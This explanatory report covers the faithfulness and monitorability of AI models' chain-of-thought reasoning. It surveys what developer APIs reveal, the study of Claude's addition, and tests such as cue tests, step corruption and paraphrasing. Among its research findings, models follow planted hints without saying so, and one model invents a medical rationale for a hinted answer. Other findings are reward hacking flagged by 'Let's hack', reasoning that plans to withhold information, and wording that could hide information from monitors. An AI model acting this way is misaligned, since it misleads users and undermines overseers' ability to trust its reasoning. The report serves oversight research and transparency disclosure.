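# Telling Users and Regulators What an AI Model's Stated Reasoning Does Not Show

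## What a model's stated reasoning is

Many AI models write out working before they answer a question. Given a geometry problem, such a model might note which side of the triangle is missing, calculate its length, and add up the sides before stating a result. Researchers call this working the *chain of thought*. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and people use it as one. Students look in it for the reason behind a solution, and companies scan it for signs that a model is cheating. Its reliability for these purposes depends on how closely it matches the computation that produced the answer, and the match is looser than it appears. Developers need some vocabulary to describe this relation accurately to users and regulators.

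### How writing out steps helps

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It runs the text so far through a series of layers, each of which performs arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each token of output takes one pass through the model.

A model has the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. A longer question gives it more to process in parallel, but no more steps in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limits what a model can do without its chain of written reasoning. One task in the paper amounts to working out the final order of five objects after a long series of shuffles. A model that writes down the current order after every shuffle can handle a series of any length, since each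 pass only has to read the previous order and apply one more shuffle. Without the written orders, the model does no better than guessing once the series is long enough. That holds for every transformer, the network design behind nearly all current models, regardless of training. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) had already shown that a transformer can carry out any calculation a circuit can, given as many written steps as the circuit has logic gates.

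In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate that the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models can perform at most 11,662 simple operations in a row between one token and the next. That is enough for many questions, but a longer series of dependent steps has to go through the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore describe the chain of thought as working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They also point out that a model has to write one on hard tasks but may only have a tendency to do so on easy ones, in which case the answer need not depend on the text.

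None of these arguments requires the text to be true, or even readable. A written token only has to carry information to the next pass. He and colleagues are explicit about this, and they mention earlier experiments in which meaningless filler tokens reproduced some of the gains from writing out steps. (Filler fits the theory: it gives the network more room to work in parallel, though no extra steps in sequence.)

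The arguments also depend on the network's design. Some experimental models feed their internal state directly back into the network without converting it to text, which allows long stretches of *latent reasoning*, computation that the model never writes out. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, nobody had confirmed such a design in a leading commercial model. Press reports attributed a step in that direction to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

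### Four things people call the model's reasoning

- The *computation* is the arithmetic inside the network. Nobody can simply read it, though researchers with access to the network's internals can study parts of it.
- The *raw chain* is the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it, before any summary or filter.
- A *reasoning summary* is a shorter text that the provider makes from the raw chain and shows in its place.
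- A *self-explanation* is a reason the model gives in its answer, or afterwards when someone asks why it answered as it did.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank almost the same list by distance from the computation. Their last tier covers any explanation that an interface or report presents. Each step away from the computation can lose information or accuracy. A summary may drop the hedges, false starts and self-corrections that a reader would need to judge how firm the reasoning was, and it may make the rest look more coherent than it was. An explanation for users may be less accurate about the process because it is meant to be clear or persuasive. Evidence about one layer therefore does not carry over to the next. For example, a developer's tests of raw chains are not evidence about the summaries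 its customers read.

### What happened with 36 + 59

Two of these layers can be far apart even for a simple sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word and got 95. When they asked how it had got that, the reply was the method children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then 3 and 5 and 1 make 9, so 95.

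The researchers found two parallel routes inside the network. One estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits, relying on a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. A total near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither route carries a 1. The researchers first traced the sum on its own, then traced the 95 in the conversation and found the same parts involved.

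The team could not easily see this from single neurons, because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. They therefore trained a more readable substitute, which approximates the network's internal activity with 30 million "features", only a few of them active at once. To learn what a feature responds to, they looked at the inputs that activate it. For arithmetic, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then drew a graph of how the features influence one another to produce the answer.

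Such a graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers tested it by changing features in the real model and watching the output. The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year, 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model's predicted year became 1998, as one would expect if the feature does the adding.

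The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Analyzing even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort, according to the companion article, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The mechanism they found is also not common to all models. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a different one in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which adds using circular representations of numbers. The original example still shows that a fluent and mathematically valid account can describe a process that did not take place.

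Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, and separately learned to do sums by being trained to get them right. Nothing makes the explanation match the method the model uses, so a mismatch need not involve deceit.

The model's account of carrying the 1 was a self-explanation. The exchange contained no raw chain, because the model answered at once. If it had written out the carrying before the answer, later passes could have used those digits, and the text might have been a fair account. But raw chains can also misreport how a model reached its answer. In another case from Lindsey and colleagues, the same model was asked to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the prompt mentioned that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote a chain in which the cosine was 0.8, but the graph indicated that it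 got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written steps.

### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is the extent to which the stated reasoning identifies the factors that caused the answer and explains how they led to it. It does not require a transcript of every operation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask for something like a good simplified model of the computation. They divide faithfulness into four conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

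In their example, the task is to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain has six steps: (1) the perimeter is the sum of the sides; (2) the longest side, the hypotenuse, is unknown; (3) Pythagoras' theorem gives it; (4) 25 + 144 = 169; (5) the square root of 169 is 13; and (6) 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

Causal relevance means that the steps make a difference. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and the model would still reach the same answer, the step was idle. Suppose the model writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then a line later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and arrives at 30 without remarking on the change. The 16 played no part in the sum. (The answer may still depend on the chain in a looser way, Barez and colleagues note, since even the botched step served as scaffolding.)

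Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the stated reasoning. If the prompt contains a false hint, such as "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may write the first five steps as it would without the hint, then copy the hint into the sixth and answer 32. The first five steps are correct, but they did not produce the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares this kind of case to a student who receives a note with the answer before an exam and then hands in a derivation that doesn't mention the note.

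A chain is complete when it includes all the critical causes. The chain that ends in 32 also fails this condition, because it omits the hint. The chain with the 16 in it fails too, because the text leaves out whatever produced the 13. One error often breaks several conditions at once, and a test that detects the error may not show which conditions it broke.

Soundness means that the reasoning meets the proper standards for its subject, such as logic or arithmetic. Writing 16 for the square root of 169 is unsound. The paper is not quite consistent about whether this condition is required. It calls soundness "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason badly, but then calls all four conditions jointly necessary. Imagine a model that takes the root to be 16, really uses the 16, and answers 33. Its chain contains a mathematical error but accurately describes where the 33 came from.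 For a disclosure, it seems better to treat the chain as faithful and report the unsoundness separately, because a reader who learns only that a chain "failed" cannot tell whether the model reasoned badly or the text misdescribed its reasoning.

### Legibility, correctness and monitorability

*Legibility* is how easily a person can follow the text. The explanation about carrying the 1 is legible but unfaithful. A chain of thought can also be faithful but illegible, when it drifts into a shorthand that the model uses in its computation but no outsider can follow. Davies and Bearman propose rating legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), separately from whether the reasoning is correct or faithful.

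Whether an answer is correct is a separate question from whether the stated reasoning describes how the model reached it. The chain with the stray 16 ends in the right perimeter but misdescribes how the model got there, while the imaginary chain ending in 33 gives the wrong perimeter but describes the model's process accurately. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is therefore no evidence that the displayed working produced the answers.

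*Monitorability* is how well an overseer can detect particular behaviour, such as cheating, by reading the chain. It depends on the overseer as much as on the text. Li and colleagues describe a model that answers a history question correctly until the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours a wrong option, and then switches. An automated monitor that has the right answer can flag the switch, but so could a simple check of the final answer, so the monitor's success does not show whether the chain is faithful. In another case, a model wrongly argued that hidden null characters would make a piece of code overflow its memory. The monitors accepted the argument even though they had the reference answer, while human reviewers given the same material rejected it. The monitors' failure is not evidence either way about whether the chain reflected the model's computation.

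A chain of thought can also omit a good deal and still be worth monitoring. Korbak and colleagues report that models that cheat on a task sometimes write "Let's hack" first. A monitor can detect the cheating from little more than that phrase.

Researchers use "monitorability" to mean different things, so developers' figures may not be comparable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the text for legibility and coverage (roughly, how much of the necessary reasoning is on the page). Li and colleagues instead require a named kind of monitor to beat a baseline on cases held back for the test. A chain of thought could score well on legibility and coverage but do badly on this detection test.

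### Who needs to know, and for what

A disclosure about stated reasoning has three audiences, and each has a different decision to make.

Users have to decide whether to rely on an answer and what to check first. The stated reasoning can be useful for this even when it is unfaithful, because an argument can be good whether or not it led the model to its answer. For example, anyone can confirm that 25 + 144 = 169 without knowing how the model got that result. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar patients in its training data and explains it from the textbook. The explanation helps a doctor verify the diagnosis, but it may also hide a systematic error in the copying. The aim is *informed trust*, reliance that matches how reliable the answer and the stated reasons are.

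Deployers, the organisations that build a model into their own products or decisions, must decide what they may use the model's chain of thought for. Li and colleagues give the example of a university that audits a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. On the available evidence, the university may use a monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in cases like those tested. It may not show students the chain of thought as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. It may treat the answer as based on the written reasoning, but only provisionally, until somebody tests whether changing the reasoning changes the answer.

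Regulators have to decide whether to accept a developer's claim that it can oversee a model by reading its chain of thought, and whether to step in if that ability is weakening. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish indicators so that a decline shows before monitoring fails. For this, regulators need figures they can compare across models, and outside evaluators with enough access to the raw chains to check those figures.

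## Which text users see, and what developers say about it

A disclosure should first state whether the user sees the raw chain of thought, a summary of the reasoning, or only the answer. Most of the leading commercial models never show users the raw chain.

### What each developer releases

Developers describe what they release in the documentation for their programming interfaces (APIs), which other companies use to build the models into products. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Anthropic's *Thinking*, xAI's *Reasoning*, Google's guide to thinking in its Gemini models, and two pages from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the English *Thinking Mode* and the newer Chinese *思考模式*.

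| Developer | Most that the API returns | What it returns by default | Date of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | No reasoning text | Undated; recommends GPT-5.5, so it predates GPT-6 |
| Anthropic | Summary | No reasoning text on newer models; a summary on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Undated; covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google | Summary | No reasoning text | Undated; uses Gemini 3.8 Flash in its examples |
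| xAI | Summary, for Grok 4.7 | Summary, judging by the sample request | 23 November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Chain of thought as text | Chain of thought as text | Undated; the English page announces a change for early August 2026 |

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw chain when hosting a gpt-oss model, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It says the models OpenAI hosts itself will not offer this "for the time being". DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so an outsider can run a DeepSeek model and check whether the text from the company's API looks like what the model writes.

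The documentation covers only the API. The company that builds a chat app or a bank's assistant also affects what users see, since it may request a summary and then not display it. Fortune (2025) reported in January that DeepSeek showed users its model's reasoning, while ChatGPT's o1-preview hid its own. Each product therefore needs its own statement of what it shows.

Such a statement also needs a date and a model version, because what models return has changed quickly. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and the Claude 4 models return a summary. Newer Claude models return neither unless the developer asks for the summary. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o3 model, called Anthropic's policy the most transparent because it showed the full chain of thought, but no current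 Claude model does this.

### When no reasoning appears

When the reasoning display is blank, the model may have answered without writing any reasoning, as Claude models can do on simple requests, or it may have reasoned at length while the provider withheld the text. By default, Anthropic's newer models return an empty reasoning field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer can send back in the next turn but can't read. The customer pays for the reasoning tokens whether or not the text is shown.

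A summary can also be missing when a developer expects one. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Under three prompts, the summary came back empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, though the models averaged between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning. The researchers graded only the answers because they found nothing reliable to score in the summaries. Google's Japanese-language documentation, *Gemini の思考*, also tells developers to expect empty or absent summaries, and notes that some thought content, such as images, may have no text summary.

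Developers can usually tell these cases apart because the API returns the number of reasoning tokens the model used, but their users can't unless the product shows them that information.

Anthropic is also testing a setting that hides the reasoning but shows short progress updates, which some models write between actions such as editing a file. These updates are closer to status messages than to reasoning, and a disclosure should call them status messages because someone watching a coding assistant might mistake them for its reasoning.

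### How a summary is made, and what it loses

Anthropic gives the most detail about its summaries. A separate model writes them, and the model answering the question never receives them. The displayed text therefore plays no part in producing the answer, even when the raw chain did. OpenAI mentions "summarizers" with settings such as "concise" and "detailed", but doesn't name the model behind them. Google and xAI don't identify theirs either.

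Google and Anthropic can both send a summary in pieces while the model is still reasoning, so an early piece may describe an approach that the model later drops. A summary written after the reasoning ends can leave out the dropped approach altogether.

Anthropic tells developers that summarization "preserves the key ideas", which may well be true, but hedges and dead ends matter too. Suppose a model solves a problem in two ways, gets two different results, and picks one with little confidence. A summary could describe the chosen method accurately but omit the conflicting result, which is the best reason to doubt the answer. It could also present a half-remembered figure as definite, or drop a passing mention of a hint because it adds nothing to the argument for the answer.

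Outsiders cannot easily tell how often such losses happen. At the time of o3, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* observed that no tools existed to check a summary against the full chain. Providers that show only summaries still withhold the full chains, so outsiders have little to compare the summaries with.

A useful test would take raw chains that mention a hint and count how many of their summaries still mention it. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Developers could run it easily because they hold both texts, but a deployer cannot get the raw chain from Anthropic under any setting. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer is no substitute, because several recent Claude models may refuse, and anything they did write would be a self-explanation rather than the raw chain.

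Readers can easily mistake a summary for the original reasoning. OpenAI's sample summary for "What is the capital of France?" is written in the first person and includes the thought that it might be nice to hint at the charm of Paris. Labels in the code samples add to the confusion. Anthropic's sample prints the summary after the word "Thinking", and xAI's prints it under "Reasoning". Most of Google's samples use "Thought summary" or "Thoughts summary", but one uses just "Thought". Deployers who copy the code also copy the label, so correcting these samples would be among the easiest improvements to make.

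### What developers say about its reliability

None of the five developers warns, in its instructions for displaying reasoning, that the text may not give the real reason for the answer. OpenAI calls the text "a summary of the model's reasoning", and xAI describes its version in nearly the same words. DeepSeek explains that the model writes a chain of thought to make the final answer more accurate, but doesn't comment on whether the chain of thought is faithful.

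Google, by contrast, makes the strongest claim about what its summaries show. It advises developers who get a poor response to read the summaries to see how Gemini "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion". This is reasonable debugging advice, because a developer can spot a misread instruction, change the prompt and see whether the answer improves. But the evidence does not support so strong a claim about what caused the answer, since the summary condenses a chain of thought that may itself leave out the cause.

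Anthropic gave the clearest caution of any of these companies in an April 2025 research post. After testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, it wrote that "we can't always rely on what they tell us about their reasoning" and that a model might in some circumstances actively hide parts of its thought process. When OpenAI introduced hidden chains in September 2024, it described reading the chain as a way to "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible" (quoted in *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*). A user looking at a panel headed "Thinking" probably won't see these statements, though researchers will.

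The warning users see is about mistakes in general. In an undated document on how its models work, DeepSeek reports that it warns users that content is AI-generated and may be inaccurate, using labels on the welcome page, at the end of generated text and at the bottom of the interface.

An accuracy warning tells users that the stated reasoning may contain mistakes, not that the model may have reached its answer another way. A user who checked every line of Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would have found no mistake, but would still have had a false idea of how the model got 95. Checking the content of stated reasoning cannot show whether the model based its answer on it.

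### When the thinking mentions a hint and the answer doesn't

If a product shows no reasoning, the answer is the only place where a user could learn what influenced it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much of this information reaches the answer in 12 open-weight models, whose thinking text is available to researchers. Young paired 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard multiple-choice test sets, with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access to the answer key. The models chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to in 10,506 of roughly 35,000 responses, and the analysis covers only those 10,506.

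Young then searched the thinking text and the answer separately for words that would reveal the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Thinking text does not | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The thinking text mentioned the hint in 9,222 cases, and the answer also mentioned it in only 37% of those. The answer almost never mentioned a hint that the thinking text left out. Reading both texts would therefore have revealed many more of the hints than reading the answer alone, though about one case in eight had no matching word in either text.

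The share of cases in which only the thinking text mentioned the hint varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, mentioned the hint in its thinking text in 93.0% of cases but in none of its 819 answers. *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion paper on the same data, reports that an AI judge that read the reasoning rated this model faithful 84.9% of the time, the second-highest score of the twelve. A developer that published only this score would mislead users who see only the answers.

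Where models mentioned the hint also depended on the kind of hint. When they followed the professor, they mentioned the hint in both texts in 58.8% of cases. When they used the unauthorized answer, they mentioned it only in the thinking text in 62.7% of cases.

The 55.4% figure includes answers that give no explanation, however, so it does not measure how often explanations mislead. Young read more than 60 cases closely and found that the models with the widest gaps usually answered with a single letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash's reasoning reached A as the correct answer, then mentioned that the answer key gave C and switched to C. Its answer was only "C", which conceals the hint but gives no false reason for the choice.

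Other answers invented arguments for the hinted option. On a question about urinary catheters, DeepSeek R1's thinking text supported option B, but its answer defended the hinted option, D, with an argument about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the thinking. This failure is more serious for a user, who would come away with an invented medical rationale. By Young's count, R1 was one of the more open models, with only 23.7% of cases in the thinking-only group. Young does not report how common such invented arguments are, and the keyword counts can't show it.

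Keyword matching has other weaknesses. Young calls it conservative because it can miss references to a hint that use other words. But the lists for some hints include ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which could appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Thinking texts are typically longer than answers and so have more chances for a false match, which probably makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. This is less of a problem for the results for the professor and the unauthorized answer. Some responses also hit a length limit before the answer was complete, which Young estimates could shift the overall figure by at most about three percentage points.

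Young suggests that the gap comes from training that rewards only correct final answers, so nothing encourages the model to repeat its mention of the hint in the answer. The study does not test this explanation. However, the thinking text of at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B, included a plan not to state that option D was false, "to avoid confusion".

Young tested no closed models and no reasoning summaries. Another model writes the summary from the raw chain of thought, so the summary might mention a hint more or less often than the answer does. Developers who want to tell users what a summary reveals will have to test the summaries themselves.

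## Testing whether stated reasoning matches the computation

Nobody can compare a chain of thought with the computation line by line, so testers change something, such as the question or the chain. They then check whether the answer and the stated reasons respond as they should if those reasons were the real ones. The main tests catch different mismatches, so a chain can pass one test and fail another.

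| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester counts | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue test | Adds a hint to the question | Chains that mention the hint, among answers the hint switched | A known influence missing from the text | Influences nobody planted; errors in the rest of the chain |
| Deleting or corrupting steps | Cuts, blanks out or falsifies part of the chain | Answers that change | Steps that play no part in the answer | Causes the chain leaves out |
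| Paraphrasing | Rewords the chain but keeps its meaning | Answers that change | Information carried by the wording alone | Omissions; chains the model ignores |
| Prediction test | Alters details of the question | Correct predictions of the new answer, with and without the explanation | Explanations that don't fit the model's behaviour in similar cases | False accounts that still predict the right answers |
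| Inspecting activations | Nothing, or single features inside the network | Internal features that drive the answer | Shortcuts that leave no trace in the text | Whatever the tools can't decode |

Corrupting or paraphrasing a chain of thought requires the raw text and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. Inspecting activations requires access to the network. For most closed models, only the developer can run these tests.

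### The cue test

A tester asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different option. If the answer moves to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the move, and a complete chain should mention it. A grader, usually another model, reads the chain to see whether it does. The score is

$$F = \frac{\text{switched answers whose chain acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hinted option}}$$

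Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct choice always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, such biases cut accuracy by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the ordering. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) then tested models trained to reason at length. According to Anthropic's summary of their paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

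Some answers change between two runs for no particular reason, and a few of those land on the hinted option by luck. Their chains have no influence to report, so counting them makes the score too low. Chen and colleagues estimate how many there are from the answers that moved to some other option, which the hint can't explain. Take questions with *n* options where the model's first answer was not the hinted one. Let *p* be the share on which the answer moves to the hinted option, and *q* the share on which it moves to any of the *n* − 2 others. If stray moves spread evenly, each option attracts *q*/(*n* − 2) of the questions, including the hinted one. The fraction of switches that the hint really caused, and the corrected score, are then

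$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p} \qquad\qquad F_{\text{norm}} = \min\left(\frac{F}{\alpha},\,1\right)$$

The assumption that stray answer changes spread evenly across the options is weak when the hint gives the right answer. A model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second try, so stray changes land on the hinted option more often than on the others. *CRoS* (2026) avoids this problem by using only false hints, on questions the model answers correctly without a hint. Its questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to match the hinted answer by chance.

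### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 four-option questions, each with a hint toward an option the model did not choose when asked without the hint. The model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions, and its stated reasoning mentions the hint on 60 of those. The score is 60/200, or 30%.

With only 200 cases the score is fairly uncertain. One standard measure is the Wilson interval, which Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, use for proportions of this kind:

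$$\frac{F + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}$$

With *F* = 0.3, *N* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 37%. This assumes the 200 cases are independent. If a developer tries six hints on the same question, the six measurements are related and the true uncertainty is larger.

Now suppose the answer moved to one of the two remaining options on another 40 questions, an average of 20 per option. Then about 20 of the 200 switches were probably luck, so α = 1 − 0.04/(2 × 0.2) = 0.9 and the corrected score is 33%, or 60 out of 180.

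The 30% covers only the questions on which the hint swayed the model, leaving out the other 800, and a chain that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else. The figure is therefore not the share of the model's chains that are faithful. It also does not estimate how often something sways the model in ordinary use, because the developer planted the hint. A hospital worried about the effect of a patient's race on a diagnosis would learn little from a score based on professors' opinions.

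### Scores for 12 open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Young ran the cue test on a much larger scale, with 5,976 unhinted runs and 35,856 hinted ones. For each question, all six kinds of hint pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option, so that differences between the hints' effects would not come from differences between the options. Models changed their answer to the hinted option in 20.2% to 44.6% of hinted runs, depending on the model.

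With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation (R² = 0.07). For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the hints that leaked the grading rule but 24.2% of the professor's opinions. An overall score therefore depends on the mix of hints. Young's overall score of 69.7% counts every switched answer once, so the hints that models follow most get the most weight. Weighting the five text hints equally would lower the score to 63.3%. Young left out the sixth hint, which moved the target to position A, because it switched too few answers.

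Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young gives three possible reasons: more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a more generous grader. The study can't separate their effects, but a companion paper isolates the grader's.

### How much depends on the grader

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, graded the reasoning chains for the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways. A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the chains. When a panel of three models also judged the chains that the search had not matched, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every chain on its own, found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

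| Hint | Switched answers | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Leaked grading rule | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answers | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

(Young's search-only rates for the separate hints average about 82%, which does not fit the overall 74.4%, so that figure needs some caution.)

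The graders disagree mainly because they apply different standards. The text search accepts any mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet was told to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. If a chain notes that a professor favours C, works through the options, and settles on C as if independently, the search counts it as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet may not. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the search and panel accepted 883 chains that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted two that they rejected. The stricter standard seems closer to faithfulness, since such a chain mentions the professor but misdescribes how the opinion affected the answer.

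The choice of grader also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve under the search and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third.

Young had no human labels, so the study can't show which grader was more accurate. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked their grader, a small open-weight model, against their own reading. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. It still agreed with them 80% of the time because most chains in their data plainly didn't mention the hint.

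A grader with the same error rates would be right about only 22 of the 60 chains in the invented example and would miss about 48 others. The true count would be near 70, so the score would be roughly right even though the grader missed most of those chains. A developer who reports a cue-test score should also report the grader's error rates on both kinds of chain. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) leaves out cue tests because the results are so sensitive to how a grader identifies an acknowledgement.

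### Deleting and corrupting steps

The cue test checks whether the stated reasoning names a cause of the answer. Researchers can also alter the reasoning to check whether it is itself a cause. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested several such alterations on Claude models and found that the reasoning's influence on the answer varied greatly by task.

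The simplest test is to replace the whole chain with dots and see whether the answer changes. A finer version, *early answering*, cuts the chain off after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. If a model already answers 30 cm after the first line of the perimeter problem, its answer didn't depend on the other five. *CASE* (2026) measures this dependence by plotting how likely the model is to give its final answer against how much of the chain it has seen. The larger the area above that curve, the more the answer depends on the later steps.

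A tester can also plant a mistake. In the perimeter problem, the tester might change 25 + 144 = 169 to 25 + 144 = 196 and let the model continue. A model that uses the line should take the hypotenuse to be 14 and answer 31. If it still answers 30, either it didn't use the line or it corrected the error, perhaps without saying so.

Counting only changed answers misses cases where the model merely becomes less sure. *LIFT* (2025) therefore scores each step by the change in the probability of the original answer:

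$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

*a* is the original answer, *q* is the question, and *r* is the original chain. *r*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the chain after the tester has replaced step *i* and the model has rewritten everything after it. A score of 2 means the change made the original answer about 7.4 times less likely.

These tests can't find a cause that the chain leaves out. For the model that copied a false hint into its last step and answered 32 cm, corrupting that step would probably change the answer, so the chain would pass even though it never mentions the hint. *CASE* partly fills this gap by keeping the chain and replacing the question. If the answer still changes, something in the question affected it without passing through the chain.

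A chain of thought that accurately describes the model's computation can also fail these tests. Many models can find the perimeter of a 5-12-13 triangle without writing anything, so deleting an accurate chain doesn't change the answer. This makes comparisons between models unreliable, because a model's score depends partly on which questions are easy for it. Bentham and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, adjusted one of Lanham's measures for models' bias toward certain answer letters. The adjusted measure correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), which raises doubts about whether it measures faithfulness at all.

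The evidence is weaker still for single chains. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared several of these tests with labels that marked each chain as faithful or not. Planting mistakes did best on a set of algebra problems, but its agreement with the labels ranged from 54 for Llama 3.1 8B to 11 for Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Early answering matched the labels for 89% of GPT-4o's chains but scored −5 on the same scale. Few of these chains were unfaithful, so a test could be right most of the time while finding hardly any of the unfaithful ones.

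### Paraphrasing the chain

A chain of thought could carry information in its wording that a reader would never notice. For example, the choice of synonym could encode which option the model should pick in later passes. Researchers can test for this by having another model paraphrase the chain and the original model answer from the paraphrase. If many answers change, they depended on more than the plain meaning of the text.

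An answer that stays the same after paraphrasing is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the chain's meaning or ignored the chain altogether. A developer can only tell which by also deleting the chain. Paraphrasing doesn't reveal omissions either, because an accurate paraphrase of a chain that leaves out the hint also leaves it out. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, paraphrasing scored 36 as a detector of unfaithful chains for GPT-4o and 21 for Llama 3.1 8B, but about 2 for both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

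### Chains that use a hint without mentioning it

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their view, text has to compress a computation that runs along many paths at once, so a chain can leave out the hint and still describe much of what the model did.

Researchers ran a cue test on three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning chains failed it in every setting. They then ran other tests on the failed chains. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with one kind of hint. They also altered the network's weights to make it "unlearn" one reasoning step at a time. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

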